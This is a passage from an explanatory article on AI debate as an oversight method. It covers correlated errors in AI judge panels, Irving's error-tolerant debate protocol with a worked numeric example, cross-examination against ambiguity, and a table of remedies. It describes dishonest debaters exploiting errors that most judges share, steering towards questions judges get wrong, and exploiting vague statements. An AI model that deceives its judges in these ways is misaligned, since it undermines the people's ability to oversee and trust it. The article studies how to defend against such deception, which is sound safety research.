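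Voting can reduce every error in the table except the one in the last row, which is also the error a trained debater would look for. More generally, *Odds Law* (2026) states that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which some shared influence makes its members more likely to be wrong than right.

AI judges seem to share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together provided about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel did not clearly outperform its best member. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten three-model panels. The best panel scored 89.61 per cent, and the best single model scored 89.55. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that choosing models from different families did not make their errors independent.

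Variety among AI judges helped somewhat when they discussed a debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised judges' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent on seven-member panels of different models, but did not raise it among copies of one model. The judges on the mixed panels also had different simulated personalities, so the researchers could not tell whether the variety of models or of personalities helped.

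Human panels may make more varied errors than AI panels, especially if organisers recruit people with different beliefs or train them differently. But Carro and colleagues say their results concern average rather than worst-case performance. A debater trained against a panel would learn to look for arguments that fool most of its members.

### Rules that allow for some errors

Irving's 2025 proposal deals with errors that most judges share. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small, known fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If developers do know which ones, they can handle those questions separately.

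One debater argues that a statement is true, and an opponent tries to refute it. Before the debate, the opponent chooses a rule that flags questions the judge might get wrong. The share of questions it flags cannot exceed the judge's assumed error rate. If the outcome later depends on a flagged question, the opponent can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win only with an argument that holds up despite these replacements.

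Suppose a debate can draw on 1,000 equally likely questions and judges err on at most 1 per cent of them, so the opponent can overrule ten answers. Say a claim is true if at least 16 of 30 pieces of evidence are sound, and the judge assesses each piece separately. If 26 are sound and the judge recognises them, the claim survives because 16 remain after the opponent overrules ten. If only 15 are sound, the judge may mistakenly accept up to ten of the others, but the opponent can overrule all of those and the claim fails. A claim that needed all 30 pieces to be sound would lose even if it were true, because the opponent would need to overrule only one.

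Judge training would make this protocol more useful. If training halved the error rate, the opponent could overrule only five answers, and a true claim would need 21 sound pieces of evidence instead of 26. To get this benefit, training must lower systematic error on the questions that matter, and someone must be able to show that it has.

The hardest choice is which questions to count when measuring judges' error rate. A rate measured on ordinary questions could be far too low, because trained debaters may steer towards questions that judges get wrong. A reader responding to the proposal raised a problem with using a very broad set of questions. Any one topic is a tiny part of such a set, so the opponent could flag every question about that topic, and no honest argument would survive. Developers could instead count the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, though the debaters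 may change those questions as they learn.

Developers also need to estimate the error rate, which is difficult when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggested comparing judges with larger teams of experts who have more time. Failing that, developers could raise the allowance for errors until the system stopped being useful, then lower it slightly, but this would base the allowance on usefulness rather than safety.

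In practice, a rule that covers every possible question is also too large to write down, so Irving proposed saving a copy of the opponent at the start of the debate and consulting it whenever a question comes up. The copy would have to anticipate a great deal about the debate before it happened.

### Which part of the worst case each remedy could reduce

Training, selection and panels make some misleading arguments less likely to succeed. Restricting debaters rules out some arguments altogether, and Irving's protocol limits what a debater can gain from a wrong answer.

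| Remedy | Could reduce | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Errors from tactics that judges have learned to notice | Errors from new tactics, hidden flaws and the trainers' own mistakes |
| Selecting judges | Errors that only some people make | Errors that everyone makes |
| Panels | Chance errors, and errors that a minority of judges make | Errors that most judges make on the same question |
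| Restricting debaters | Errors from arguments the rules forbid | Errors from misleading arguments the rules allow |
| Allowing for errors | False wins that depend on a few wrong answers | False wins that depend on more errors than the rules allow for |

Selecting judges works only if the test finds the right weakness, so organisers should choose them on their performance against debaters who have practised, not on a fixed set of arguments. Judges' habits may matter as well as their scores. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that AI judges benefited from debate when they responded to a criticism by checking the answer rather than taking the critic's word for it.

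Restrictions work even if the judge's weakness remains, as the word limits on AI critics did. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to restrict ambiguity. A dishonest debater may make a vague statement and later give it whichever meaning is convenient. To prevent this, they let the opponent ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, what it meant. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot adjust its answer accordingly. UK AISI points out that experimenters cannot fully reproduce this with human debaters because they cannot save a person's state of mind.

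Every restriction also limits honest debaters, and a ban on fragile arguments excludes some true answers, so organisers should find out what caused an error before choosing a remedy. They could show each debate that ended in a wrong verdict to a new group of judges. If only a few of them repeat the mistake, a panel would probably have prevented it. If the same people keep making mistakes that few others repeat, organisers could stop using them as judges. If nearly everyone makes the mistake, experts should look for a clue in the transcript that could have revealed it. Trainers can teach judges to notice such a clue, but if there is none, only a change to the debate itself is likely to help.
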